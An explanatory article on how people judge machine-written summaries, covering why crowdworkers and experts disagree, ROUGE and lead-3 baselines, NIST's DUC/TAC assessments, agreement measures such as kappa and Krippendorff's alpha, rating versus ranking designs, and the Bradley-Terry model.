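# Human evaluation of summaries, and why crowdworkers and experts disagree

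## What judges of a summary are asked, and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text conveys a longer one. Researchers in natural language processing use it to compare programs that summarize news stories, scientific papers, conversations and other documents. Judges may score each summary on a scale, choose the better of two, or count the pieces of information it conveys. Some judges are experts trained in summarization, language assessment or the subject matter. Others are crowdworkers, hired for short paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The two groups often score the same summaries differently. This matters both for ranking programs and for training AI, because developers also use such judgments to train reward models, which predict what people would prefer and so shape how other models write.

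Judges can differ without any of them being careless. Take as the source, meaning the text that a summary condenses, this invented news item:

> The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months from 1 March. In December engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's supports. Buses will go by Station Road, and the county will pay half of the £2 million repair.

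Summary A reads: "Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge for six weeks from 1 March because of cracks in its supports. Buses will go by Station Road, and the county will pay half of the £2 million repair." Summary B reads: "Harwick's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from 1 March."

Summary A gets the length of the closure wrong and nearly everything else right. Summary B has no errors but omits the cracks, the length of the closure, the bus route and the cost. A judge who puts accuracy first will prefer B, since a shopkeeper near the bridge who relied on A would make bad plans, but a judge who cares most about how much a reader learns may well prefer A. If the instructions say only "choose the better summary", each judge has to decide alone how many omissions are as bad as one error.

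People disagree about what a summary should contain even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked workers to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences on which they based their summaries. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, and the five workers on each article highlighted an average of 5.4 different sentences. At least three of the five agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article, and all five agreed on 0.03. When workers instead had to write summaries that answered three questions about the article, these figures rose to 1.39 and 0.25. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because the first task didn't specify what the reader wanted to know, but much of it remained when the questions specified this.

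The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the field's main evaluations for a decade, tried a similar remedy. Its *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines* describe importance as "highly subjective and content-dependent", and the organizers gave both the people and the programs writing summaries a list of aspects to cover for each of five categories of news. For accidents and natural disasters, the list included the date, place, causes, casualties and rescue efforts, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Summarization Methods* (Ermakova, Cossu and Mothe, 2019).

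### References, ROUGE and the first three sentences

The two main kinds of machine-written summary are extractive, which copies sentences from the source, and abstractive, which puts the content into new words. Summaries A and B are both abstractive. Copying avoids many factual errors, but not all of them. For example, a sentence that begins with "she" can end up next to a sentence about a different woman. Abstractive systems had a worse record. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues inspected 200 abstractive summaries by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60.

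Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have mostly relied on automatic metrics, which for many years meant ROUGE. ROUGE compares a summary with one or more reference summaries written by people and counts the words they share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The original score is recall, the number of matches divided by the number of words or word pairs in the references. Later work usually combines recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that match, so that a program cannot raise its score simply by writing more.

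Shared words are a rough guide to shared meaning. Lin (2004), who developed ROUGE, gave the example of a reference that reads "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words and one of its three word pairs, so they tie on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 even though the second reverses who killed whom. (ROUGE-L does separate them, by three words to two.) Summary A would lose only one matching word for writing "weeks" where a reference had "months". A program can also exploit the metric. *The Challenging Task of Summary Evaluation* (Lloret, Plaza and Aker, 2017) describes a summarizer that Jonas Sjöbergh built in 2007 to greedily pick high-scoring words. People found its output poor, but it reached a ROUGE-1 recall of 41%, a respectable figure at the time. Good summaries can also score badly. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues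 compared summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, with those of systems trained specially for summarization. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reports that people preferred GPT-3's summaries, although they scored much lower on the automatic metrics.

A score also means little without a baseline. For news, the usual baseline is lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article. It works because journalists put the most newsworthy information first. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to pick out the important sentences in articles from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories, nearly 60% of the choices fell in the first third of the article. On that collection, lead-3 scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, and thirteen trained systems scored between 39.5 and 41.6. Lead-3 does much worse on XSum, a collection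 whose makers removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the reference. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports a ROUGE-1 of 40.4 for lead-3 on CNN/DailyMail and 16.3 on XSum. A system's high score can therefore be due largely to how newspapers lay out stories, and only a human reader can tell whether a system that beats lead-3 by one point writes better summaries.

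### From a set of texts to a ranking

NIST held the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) from 2001 to 2007. According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, the aim was to advance automatic summarization and let researchers take part in large-scale experiments. Research groups submitted their systems' summaries, and NIST's trained assessors judged them. Participation grew from 15 groups to more than three dozen. In 2008 DUC became the summarization track of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which kept the same arrangement for general news through 2011. Nearly every human evaluation since has followed NIST's steps, although few have had its resources.

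The organizer first chooses texts and systems. For DUC 2005, assessors picked topics that interested them, read the documents on each topic, and selected 25 to 50 documents per topic, according to NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. Research groups that evaluate their own systems work on a smaller scale. Steen's *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization* surveyed 95 human evaluations from papers of 2017 to 2019 and found that they most commonly used 20 to 34 documents. The choice of texts limits the conclusions that the results can support. Dai and colleagues cite a comparison in which some automatic metrics correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news and at roughly zero on biomedical texts.

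NIST's assessors wrote reference summaries as well as scoring. In TAC 2011, four of them read the articles on each topic and each wrote a 100-word summary, so they knew the material well. Few university groups can employ such a staff, so they turn to colleagues, students or crowdworkers, and use the word "expert" loosely. Dai and colleagues observe that in most studies of news summaries, it means somebody with experience in summarization or language processing, who may have little in common with the people who write or read such summaries for a living. Crowdworkers are attractive because they are fast. In one project that Dai and colleagues describe, five crowdworkers per item produced 7,000 annotations in a day, while three students needed about ten days for 4,200.

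At TAC 2011, an assessor scored each summary for readability and overall responsiveness, each on a five-point scale. The readability score ignored whether the content was relevant, while the responsiveness score covered both content and readability. The Pyramid method separately scored content by the pieces of information that a summary shared with the four references.

The organizer averages the scores that different judges gave to a summary, then averages over all the summaries that a system produced, and ranks the systems by the result. This produces a ranking even when the differences between systems are not real. Over, Dang and Harman (2007) concluded in *DUC in context* that in the first six years of DUC, most automatic summaries did not differ significantly from one another and seldom beat simple baselines that exploited the structure of news articles. Significance tests are meant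 to prevent readers from mistaking chance differences for real ones, but the usual tests treat every rating as independent. Ratings from the same judge are not independent, because a strict judge is strict with every summary. In simulations with his own rating data, Steen found that ignoring this dependence could raise the rate of false positives as much as eightfold.

Readers often cannot check a published evaluation for this problem. A study that collected three ratings for each of 100 summaries could have used three people or three hundred, and only 26 of the 95 evaluations in Steen's survey described their design in enough detail to tell. When he repeated the survey on papers from two 2024 conferences, 8 of the 23 papers included a human evaluation, and only one of those 8 reported a statistical test.

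### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is percent agreement, which is how often they give the same answer. But judges can also agree by chance. Suppose two judges label 100 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable, and each calls 90 of them acceptable. If both had picked their 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 for "acceptable" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "unacceptable"), so an agreement of 86% would be only about four percentage points above chance.

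Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. In the example, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which means the judges' agreement was about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

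Kappa in this form treats all disagreements alike, which suits labels but not scales. A judge who gives a 4 where another gives a 5 has nearly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha allows for that, and it also copes with missing ratings and with more than two judges, which explains its popularity in summarization research. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

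Here D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings of the same summary, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool, whichever summaries they belong to. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and judges who disagree systematically can score below 0. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. On an interval scale, where the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5, the distance is the squared difference. Two raters who score four summaries might produce these figures:

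| | Rater A | Rater B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Summary 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Summary 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Summary 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences average 0.5, which is D<sub>o</sub>. D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference when each of the eight ratings (1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5) is compared with every other. The 28 pairs have squared differences that add up to 112, so the average is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875. On the same ratings, percent agreement is 50%, and kappa, which treats a 1 and a 2 as a complete disagreement, is 0.33. Readers can learn very little from an agreement figure unless the study names the coefficient and the scale.

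Alpha depends on the summaries as well as on the judges. If rater A gives 4, 4, 5, 5 and rater B gives 5, 4, 5, 4, they again differ by one point on two of the four summaries, so D<sub>o</sub> is still 0.5. But every rating is now a 4 or a 5, so D<sub>e</sub> falls to 0.57 and alpha drops to 0.125. This happens because the summaries differ less in quality, as is usual when all the systems in a study write well. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the coefficient, advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.8, and Steen notes that many evaluations of machine-written text fall short of that.

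Trained assessors are sometimes inconsistent even with themselves. Teams at TAC could enter two versions of a system, which sometimes produced identical summaries. NIST shuffled the summaries on each topic, so an assessor would score the same text twice, typically among dozens of others. *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) used these accidental repeats, about 60 pairs for each of seven assessors in 2011, to compute an interval alpha for every assessor. The values ran from 0.49 to 0.93 for responsiveness and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability. Pyramid scores were steadier, at 0.87 to 0.98, partly because an assessor who finds different pieces of information on the second reading can still arrive at a similar total.

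### Single summaries and whole systems

NIST's rankings held up even though one assessor can differ that much from one reading to the next, because a ranking rests on averages. Suppose that a judge's scores are off by about one point at random. Over 100 texts, the error in a system's average shrinks to about a tenth of a point, since the error in an average of independent scores falls with the square root of their number. A half-point gap between two systems then stands out, even though the judge's scores for any one text could easily put the worse summary ahead. Owczarzak and colleagues removed all the topics judged by the two least consistent assessors for responsiveness and recalculated the system scores. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.989, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

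Researchers therefore distinguish two levels of analysis, especially when testing whether an automatic metric agrees with people. At the system level, they average each system's metric scores and human scores over all texts, then correlate the two sets of averages. At the summary level, they correlate the scores of individual summaries. Dai and colleagues define the summary-level figure as the correlation across systems within each source text, averaged over texts. Steen instead pools all the summaries and computes one correlation, so "summary-level" results from two studies may measure different things.

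How well a metric appears to perform can depend on whether it is compared with human judgments over systems or over single summaries. In the 2011 TAC data, ROUGE-2 correlated with responsiveness at 0.930 for systems but at 0.694 for single summaries, where Owczarzak and colleagues pooled each assessor's summaries and averaged over assessors. Kryściński and colleagues got far lower figures from thirteen newer systems on CNN/DailyMail, with five judges rating each summary for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. ROUGE-1 correlated with relevance at 0.07 across summaries, and the rank correlation between orderings of the systems was about 0.3. The likelier reason is that the thirteen systems lay within about two ROUGE points of one another, which left little difference for the metric or the judges to detect. The collection also had a single reference where TAC used four, but the correlations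 did not improve when the researchers collected up to ten.

Which level matters depends on how the judgments will be used. NIST wanted to know which systems were better, and its *TAC 2011 AESOP Task Guidelines* required an automatic metric only to find the same significant differences between systems as people do, without reversing any. For that purpose, Steen recommends a single rating per summary and as many different texts as the budget allows, because a second rating of the same summary adds less information than a first rating of a new one. Several ratings per summary are needed when the score of each summary has to be reliable, as in training a reward model, which learns from judgments of individual outputs.

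### More raters, and what they cannot fix

Reliability is the consistency of judgments across judges or across repetitions. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much it rises when a researcher averages several ratings of the same item. If one rating has reliability *R*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

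*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

If each rating is the sum of a true score and a random error, the reliability of a single rating, *R*, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the true-score variance unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *R* / (*R* + (1 − *R*)/*k*). This simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula, *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, three raters reach 0.75, five reach 2.5/3, or 0.83, and ten reach 0.91, so each further rater adds less than the one before. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2, five raters reach only 0.56.

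Unreliable ratings also limit how well any metric can correlate with them. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a metric that tracked true quality perfectly would correlate with them at no more than 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging the ratings of five such judges raises the reliability to 0.83 and the limit to 0.91. Noisy ratings can therefore make a good metric look mediocre, but they can hardly explain a correlation as low as 0.07. For a perfect metric to correlate that weakly, the ratings would need a reliability of about 0.005.

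All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If a researcher asks five judges which summary of the bridge item is more accurate, and none of them opens the source, all five may wrongly choose Summary A because its dates, route and costs sound well informed. Fifty more judges with the same habit would give the same answer, and the Spearman-Brown formula would count the habit as part of the true score. Such judgments are reliable but not valid, because they do not measure the quality the researcher asked about.

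Validity is harder to establish because the true scores are unknown. Researchers can check whether the question and procedure suit the quality being measured, but beyond that, as Steen explains, they mostly report reliability instead. Ratings that change with every new set of judges cannot be measuring a fixed property of the summaries, but reliability does not guarantee validity, since stable ratings may be measuring the wrong property.

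Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the judges did badly. Steen describes a study by Amidei and colleagues (2018) in which people rated computer-generated questions. The researchers repeatedly refined their guidelines, but agreement stayed low. In individual cases, they could often trace the differences to the judges' personal preferences and prior knowledge. Steen therefore prefers to test whether a study's conclusions are consistent by splitting the texts and the judges into two independent halves, scoring the systems on each half, and checking whether the two sets of scores agree. Stricter instructions would raise agreement faster. For example, a rule that any factual error is decisive would produce a unanimous vote for Summary B, but the researcher would still not know how many readers preferred Summary A.

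## Rating summaries on Likert scales

The most common way to collect judgments of summaries is to ask people to score them. A Likert rating, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a score on a fixed, ordered scale for one stated quality. Steen's survey of 95 human evaluations, first published in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), found such ratings in 43 of them. In another 32, judges compared or ranked summaries. Nine of these used best-worst scaling, in which judges pick only the best and worst summaries in a set. Ratings were somewhat less common when Steen looked at papers from 2024, where 4 of 11 evaluations used them and another 4 used comparisons of two summaries.

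In Steen and Markert's rating task, a judge reads one summary on a web page, without the source, because coherence can be judged from the summary alone. Below the summary are the question "Overall, how coherent do you find the summary?" and a scale from 1 ("very incoherent") to 7 ("perfectly coherent"). Short descriptions, called anchors, explain some of the numbers. A 1 means disorganized content that makes very little sense, a 4 means an understandable summary with some problems of organization, and a 7 means complete coherence. Each judge rates 25 summaries, and the researchers average the scores for each system.

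### NIST's questions

At DUC, NIST's assessors rated readability by answering five questions about each summary, which Dang (2005), in *Overview of DUC 2005*, sets out:

- Grammaticality: are there ungrammatical sentences, capitalization errors or stray formatting that make the text hard to read?
- Non-redundancy: does the summary needlessly repeat sentences or facts, or use a full name where a pronoun would do?
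- Referential clarity: can a reader easily tell whom or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to?
- Focus: does every sentence relate to the rest of the summary?
- Structure and coherence: do the sentences build on one another, or are they just "a heap of related information"?

Each answer was a number from 1 to 5, labeled "very poor", "poor", "barely acceptable", "good" and "very good". None of the questions were about factual accuracy, which was less of a worry because most systems in 2005 copied sentences from news articles without rewording them.

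Assessors scored content separately as responsiveness, the amount of information in the summary that helped to answer the question NIST had set for the topic. In 2005, they had to give each of the five scores to at least one summary on every topic. This rule spread the scores out, but a summary that scored 5 on one topic could be worse than one that scored 3 on another. Dang therefore warned against adding raw scores across topics, and NIST converted them to ranks. The assessors found it hard to sort so many summaries into five groups and preferred an absolute scale. NIST introduced one in 2006, with the same five labels as for readability.

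NIST also added a score for overall responsiveness, which covered both content and readability. *Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) explains that assessors gave this score last, without access to their earlier scores. NIST asked assessors for their "gut" reaction, and many found it helpful to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

The overall score was very different from an average of the other scores. NIST's baseline system copied the opening sentences of the most recent article on each topic. Because a journalist had written the text, the baseline beat all 34 competing systems on referential clarity (4.70) and on structure and coherence (4.22), but it came second to last on content (2.04). The mean of its five readability scores and its content score is 4.00, compared with 3.91 for the system that assessors rated best overall. Yet assessors gave the baseline an overall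 score of only 2.00, and the other system 2.84. They apparently did not think that readability could make up for missing content.

The assessors did not all give the qualities the same weight, however. For each of the ten assessors, Dang used linear regression to estimate how much the overall score depended on the other six scores. For one assessor, content had a weight of 0.73, and structure and coherence had a weight of about zero. For another, the weights were 0.20 and 0.53. These are rough estimates, because the regressions explained less than half of the variation in either assessor's overall scores. But they suggest that two trained people who agreed on every separate quality of a summary could still disagree about how good it was overall.

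### Four dimensions and a bare scale

Researchers now commonly ask about four qualities, or dimensions, which Kryściński and colleagues used in 2019. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, a collection of ratings of summaries from CNN/DailyMail, defined them as follows:

- Coherence is the quality of all the sentences together. The definition repeats NIST's wording on structure and coherence.
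- Consistency is factual agreement with the source. A consistent summary contains only statements that follow from the source, and judges should penalize invented facts.
- Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and its definition comes from NIST's question on grammaticality.
- Relevance is the selection of important content. The summary should include only important information, and judges should penalize redundancy and excess.

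Consistency is the main addition to NIST's list, and it became necessary once systems began writing their own sentences. The judges in SummEval saw an article with five summaries in random order and rated each summary from 1 to 5 on each dimension, where higher was better. One of the five was always the reference, to give every group a common point of comparison.

A bare scale like this leaves a lot for the judge to interpret. In the Harwick bridge example, Summary A had "weeks" where the source had "months". One judge might take off one point because only one word is wrong, and another might take off three because that word matters most to anyone who uses the bridge. The definition of relevance raises a similar problem for Summary B, which had no errors but few details. Everything in B is important, so a judge who reads the definition literally could give it a 5. A judge who thinks that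 selecting important content includes not leaving it out would give B a much lower score.

OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, wrote a more detailed rubric in 2020 for labelers, the people it hired to judge summaries. They were scoring summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, from 1 to 7. The anchors, slightly shortened, were these:

| | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
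|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: is the summary clear on its own? | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy: do its facts match the post? | Completely wrong, made up or the opposite of the post | At least one substantial statement that is absent from the post or contradicts it | No incorrect statements or misleading implications |
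| Coverage: does it include the important information? | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important piece of information needed to understand the situation | All the important information needed to understand the situation |
| Overall quality: how well does it represent the post? | Terrible | Okay, but could be much better | Excellent |

A summary could score no higher than 5 for accuracy if it contained anything, however small, that contradicted the post or did not appear in it. Labelers also received answers to common questions and sample summaries with the researchers' scores and explanations.

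Under this rubric, Summary A would get about 4 for accuracy because its error is substantial, while Summary B would get 7 for accuracy but at most 4 for coverage. Two labelers who followed the rubric would probably give similar scores for accuracy and coverage. They could still disagree about overall quality, because "okay" and "excellent" do not specify how many omissions are as bad as one error. Under the rule about unsupported statements, a summary that adds one harmless detail loses at least two of the seven points, whether or not any reader would mind. The rule makes scores more uniform by imposing OpenAI's view of how serious such additions are.

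Anchors do not guarantee agreement either. Steen and Markert anchored both of their rating scales, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition.

### How ratings go wrong

Some judges are stricter than others. If a strict judge gives two summaries a 2 and a 3, and a lenient judge gives them a 4 and a 5, they agree about which summary is better and by how much, but disagree on both scores. This does little harm if each judge rates every system's summary of the same text, because a judge's strictness then affects all the systems equally. NIST, for example, had one assessor score all the summaries on a topic. If judges instead rate whatever summaries they are given, a system can fall in the ranking because it happened to get strict judges.

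A second problem is the ceiling effect, in which scores pile up at the top of the scale. In SummEval, three experts who had written about summarization rated summaries of 100 articles. Of the 17 systems, 13 averaged above 4.7 for fluency, and 12 did so for consistency. An average of 4.9 means that at least 90% of the ratings were 5s, because every other rating is at least one point lower. BART and T5, two of the strongest systems, averaged 4.90 and 4.93 for fluency. Over 300 ratings each, the difference totals about nine points, and one expert who disliked sentence fragments could have reversed it. Coherence separated the systems much better, with averages from 2.28 to 4.18.

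The high fluency scores may well have been correct. Steen and Markert decided not to test fluency because, in their trials, many recent systems wrote so fluently that judges could hardly tell them apart. Adding points to the scale does not necessarily help. They used a seven-point scale for repetition, and most ratings were 7s because most summaries repeated nothing. NIST's 2005 rule that assessors use every score kept scores from clustering at the top, but it meant that the scores no longer had a fixed meaning.

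A judge's overall impression of a summary can also influence the score for every dimension, which is called a halo effect. Fabbri and colleagues suspected this of the crowdworkers who rated the same summaries as the experts. One summary was factually correct but included the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers' averages for all four dimensions were between 2.8 and 3.2.

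Averages like these are weak evidence of a halo, because five people who clicked at random would also tend to average about 3 on everything. A better test is whether each person's four scores rise and fall together from one summary to the next. But scores can also move together without a halo, since nobody can check the facts in a summary that is too garbled to understand. NIST allowed for this by telling assessors to lower the content score for poor writing only where it kept the summary from conveying information.

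The last problem is with averaging the ratings. The points on a rating scale are ordered categories, and the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose System X receives one "poor" (2) and one "very good" (5) on NIST's scale, and System Y receives two ratings of "barely acceptable" (3). X has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But if the step from "poor" to "barely acceptable" matters most to readers, the five labels might be better scored as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. X would still average 3.5, but Y would average 4.

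Statisticians can avoid the assumption of equal steps with an ordered logit model, which Steen and Markert used for their ratings:

log-odds(rating ≤ *c*) = *μ<sub>c</sub>* − (system + judge + text)

The three terms in parentheses stand for how good the system is, how generous the judge is, and how well systems do on that text. The model also allows each judge to favor particular systems, and each text to suit some systems better than others. The thresholds *μ<sub>c</sub>* mark the boundaries between categories. The model estimates them from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced. In practice, the choice of analysis may not matter much for comparing systems. Dang acknowledged that NIST's scores were ordinal and technically called for tests that use only their order, but found that such tests gave similar results to the standard analysis. The standard analysis found slightly more significant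 differences.

### Ratings compared with rankings

Some of these problems disappear if judges rank summaries instead of scoring them. A strict judge and a lenient one can produce the same ranking, and judges cannot give every summary top marks. To find out whether ranking works better, Steen and Markert took 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and five summaries of each, four by different systems and one reference. Crowdworkers rated or ranked the summaries for coherence or repetition, with a separate study for each of the four combinations. Each study had 60 judges, recruited through the online marketplace Prolific. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three judges assessed all 25 summaries in each block.

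They measured agreement on individual summaries with alpha. They measured the consistency of the system scores with the split-half method that Steen prefers, and reported the average correlation between the two halves.

| | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

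Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence, and took less of the judges' time to reach a given level of accuracy. Rating did better for repetition. Many of the summaries had little or no repetition, and the ranking task did not allow ties, so judges had to invent an order, which some complained about in their comments. Ratings that cluster at the top of the scale can therefore be a reason to keep rating, if the summaries really are equally good on that quality.

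All four methods gave consistent system scores despite low agreement on single summaries. However, the split-half figures are correlations over only five systems, some of which had very different scores. On coherence, BART averaged 5.25 out of 7 and the weakest system 3.52. Studies of systems with closer scores would need more judgments to reach the same consistency.

### Ten ratings from one judge

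Judges differ in which systems they prefer as well as in how strict they are, so it is risky to treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Suppose two systems are equally good, but half of all readers always prefer the style of System X and the other half always prefer that of System Y. If a researcher asks ten people about one text each, the chance that all ten favor the same system is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. If the researcher asks one person about ten texts, all ten answers will favor the same system. An analyst who treated these answers as ten independent votes would wrongly conclude that one system was better, because a unanimous result would seem very unlikely to occur by chance.

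Real preferences are less rigid, but the problem remains. Say that a judge's leaning toward X or Y varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the difference between the two scores on any one text also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. With *m* judges and *n* texts, where the judges share the texts out equally and each text has one judge, the variance of the average difference between the systems is

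0.25/*m* + 1/*n*

The average rating has a variance of 0.125 if ten judges rate one text each, but 0.35 if one judge rates ten texts. A single rating has a variance of 1.25, so ten ratings from one judge are only about as precise as 3.6 ratings from different judges (1.25/0.35). Giving that judge more texts helps little, because the variance never falls below 0.25, which five judges could achieve with one text each.

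Steen and Markert estimated how much this matters. They fitted the ordered logit model to their ratings, set the differences between systems to zero, and used the model to generate artificial ratings for 100 texts with three judgments per summary. Any significant difference in these data was therefore a false positive. At the usual threshold, a sound test should produce false positives 5% of the time. When the same three judges rated every summary, the standard tests produced them about 40% of the time, and with 60 judges the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each judge rated the summaries of a single text and the researchers averaged the scores for each text.

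Those rates reflect how widely preferences varied among crowdworkers judging coherence and repetition. Judges who had learned a common standard might vary less, which would lower the false-positive rate. But small panels were common in the evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed. Of the 37 that reported the number of judges, 25 had five or fewer. Forty-seven of the 95 evaluations reported no statistical analysis of their results, and most of the others used tests that assume independent ratings.

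Researchers can deal with this in the analysis by using a model that includes the judges' preferences, or by averaging scores until the remaining numbers are independent. In Steen and Markert's design, averaging the scores in each block would be enough, since no judge worked on two blocks. But neither method can make up for having too few judges. With three people rating everything, block averages would leave a single data point, and even the model with judges' preferences had much less power to detect a real difference.

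How researchers divide the summaries among judges also matters. In a crossed design, several judges rate the same summaries, and in a nested design, each judge has a separate set of texts. For the same number of judgments, nested designs had more statistical power in all of Steen and Markert's simulations. In small samples drawn from their real ratings, nested designs also reproduced the full study's system scores at least as well as crossed designs, and usually better. Steen therefore advises rating each summary only once and covering more texts. The ratings should also come from as many judges as is practical to recruit and instruct.

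## Comparing summaries in pairs and ranking them

Comparing summaries avoids some of the problems with rating scales, since a judge does not have to decide what a score of 4 means. In the simplest method, pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two summaries of the same source. This was also the most common kind of comparison in Steen and Markert's survey, where 14 evaluations used it and 9 used full rankings.

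### Pairs, ties and best-worst choices

In a forced choice, the judge must pick one summary even if the two seem equally good. The choice is then random or based on a difference the researcher didn't ask about. Many researchers therefore allow ties, but judges differ in how readily they declare them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of paintings, some judges never declared a tie, while others did so in as many as 25.7% of comparisons. Judges who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The study suggests that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality, but the same pattern would appear if those judges simply found the paintings harder to tell apart.

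A judge can also say how much better one option is. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle and "much better" for one translation or the other at each end. In 2020, OpenAI's labelers used a nine-point confidence scale. Graded answers separate clear wins from narrow ones, but they bring back part of the problem with ratings, since one judge's "much better" may be another's "better".

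For *n* summaries of one text there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an evaluation of five systems needs ten comparisons per text to cover them all. Judges who see more summaries at once can settle several pairs with one answer:

| Task, with five summaries of one text | Pairs that one answer settles, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two | 1 |
| Choose the best of five | 4 |
| Choose the best and the worst of five | 7 |
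| Rank all five | 10 |

The third of these tasks is best-worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed. A judge usually sees four items at a time and picks the best and the worst. If the judge picks A as the best and D as the worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which judges chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst. An item that appears eight times and is best five times and worst once scores 5/8 − 1/8, or 0.5.

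The main evidence for the method comes from single words and short phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers how positive 3,207 English terms were. Comparing every pair would have taken more than five million judgments, so they drew up 6,414 sets of four, with each term in eight sets, and had ten workers judge each set. Other workers rated the same terms on a nine-point scale, and both methods used the same total number of answers. When the researchers split the answers into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. About 10,000 best-worst answers were as reliable as 32,000 ratings. The gap was widest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings.

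However, a best-worst answer involves two decisions about four items, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much more effort that takes. Reading four summaries and their source can take several minutes, much longer than reading four words. The savings are also smaller for summaries, because judges normally compare only summaries of the same text, whereas any word can be compared with any other. With four systems there are only six pairs per text, so best-worst scaling replaces six short tasks with one long one.

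### Turning choices into scores

Researchers often want a score for each summary or system, as well as a list of wins and losses. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score *r* and assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

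The right-hand side is the logistic function of *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Solving for the difference gives

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(P / (1 − P))

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose that 100 people compare the two summaries of the Harwick bridge item, and 70 prefer Summary A, the detailed one that says "weeks" instead of "months". The estimated difference is ln(70/30), or 0.85. With 100 independent judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to a winning rate between 60% and 78%.

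The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If Summary B beats a third summary, C, in 60 of 100 comparisons, B leads C by ln(60/40), or 0.41. A's lead over C should then be 0.85 + 0.41, about 1.25, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. An evaluation of many systems can therefore skip some pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the systems. The results usually do not fit together exactly, so the scores are chosen to make the whole record of wins and losses most probable.

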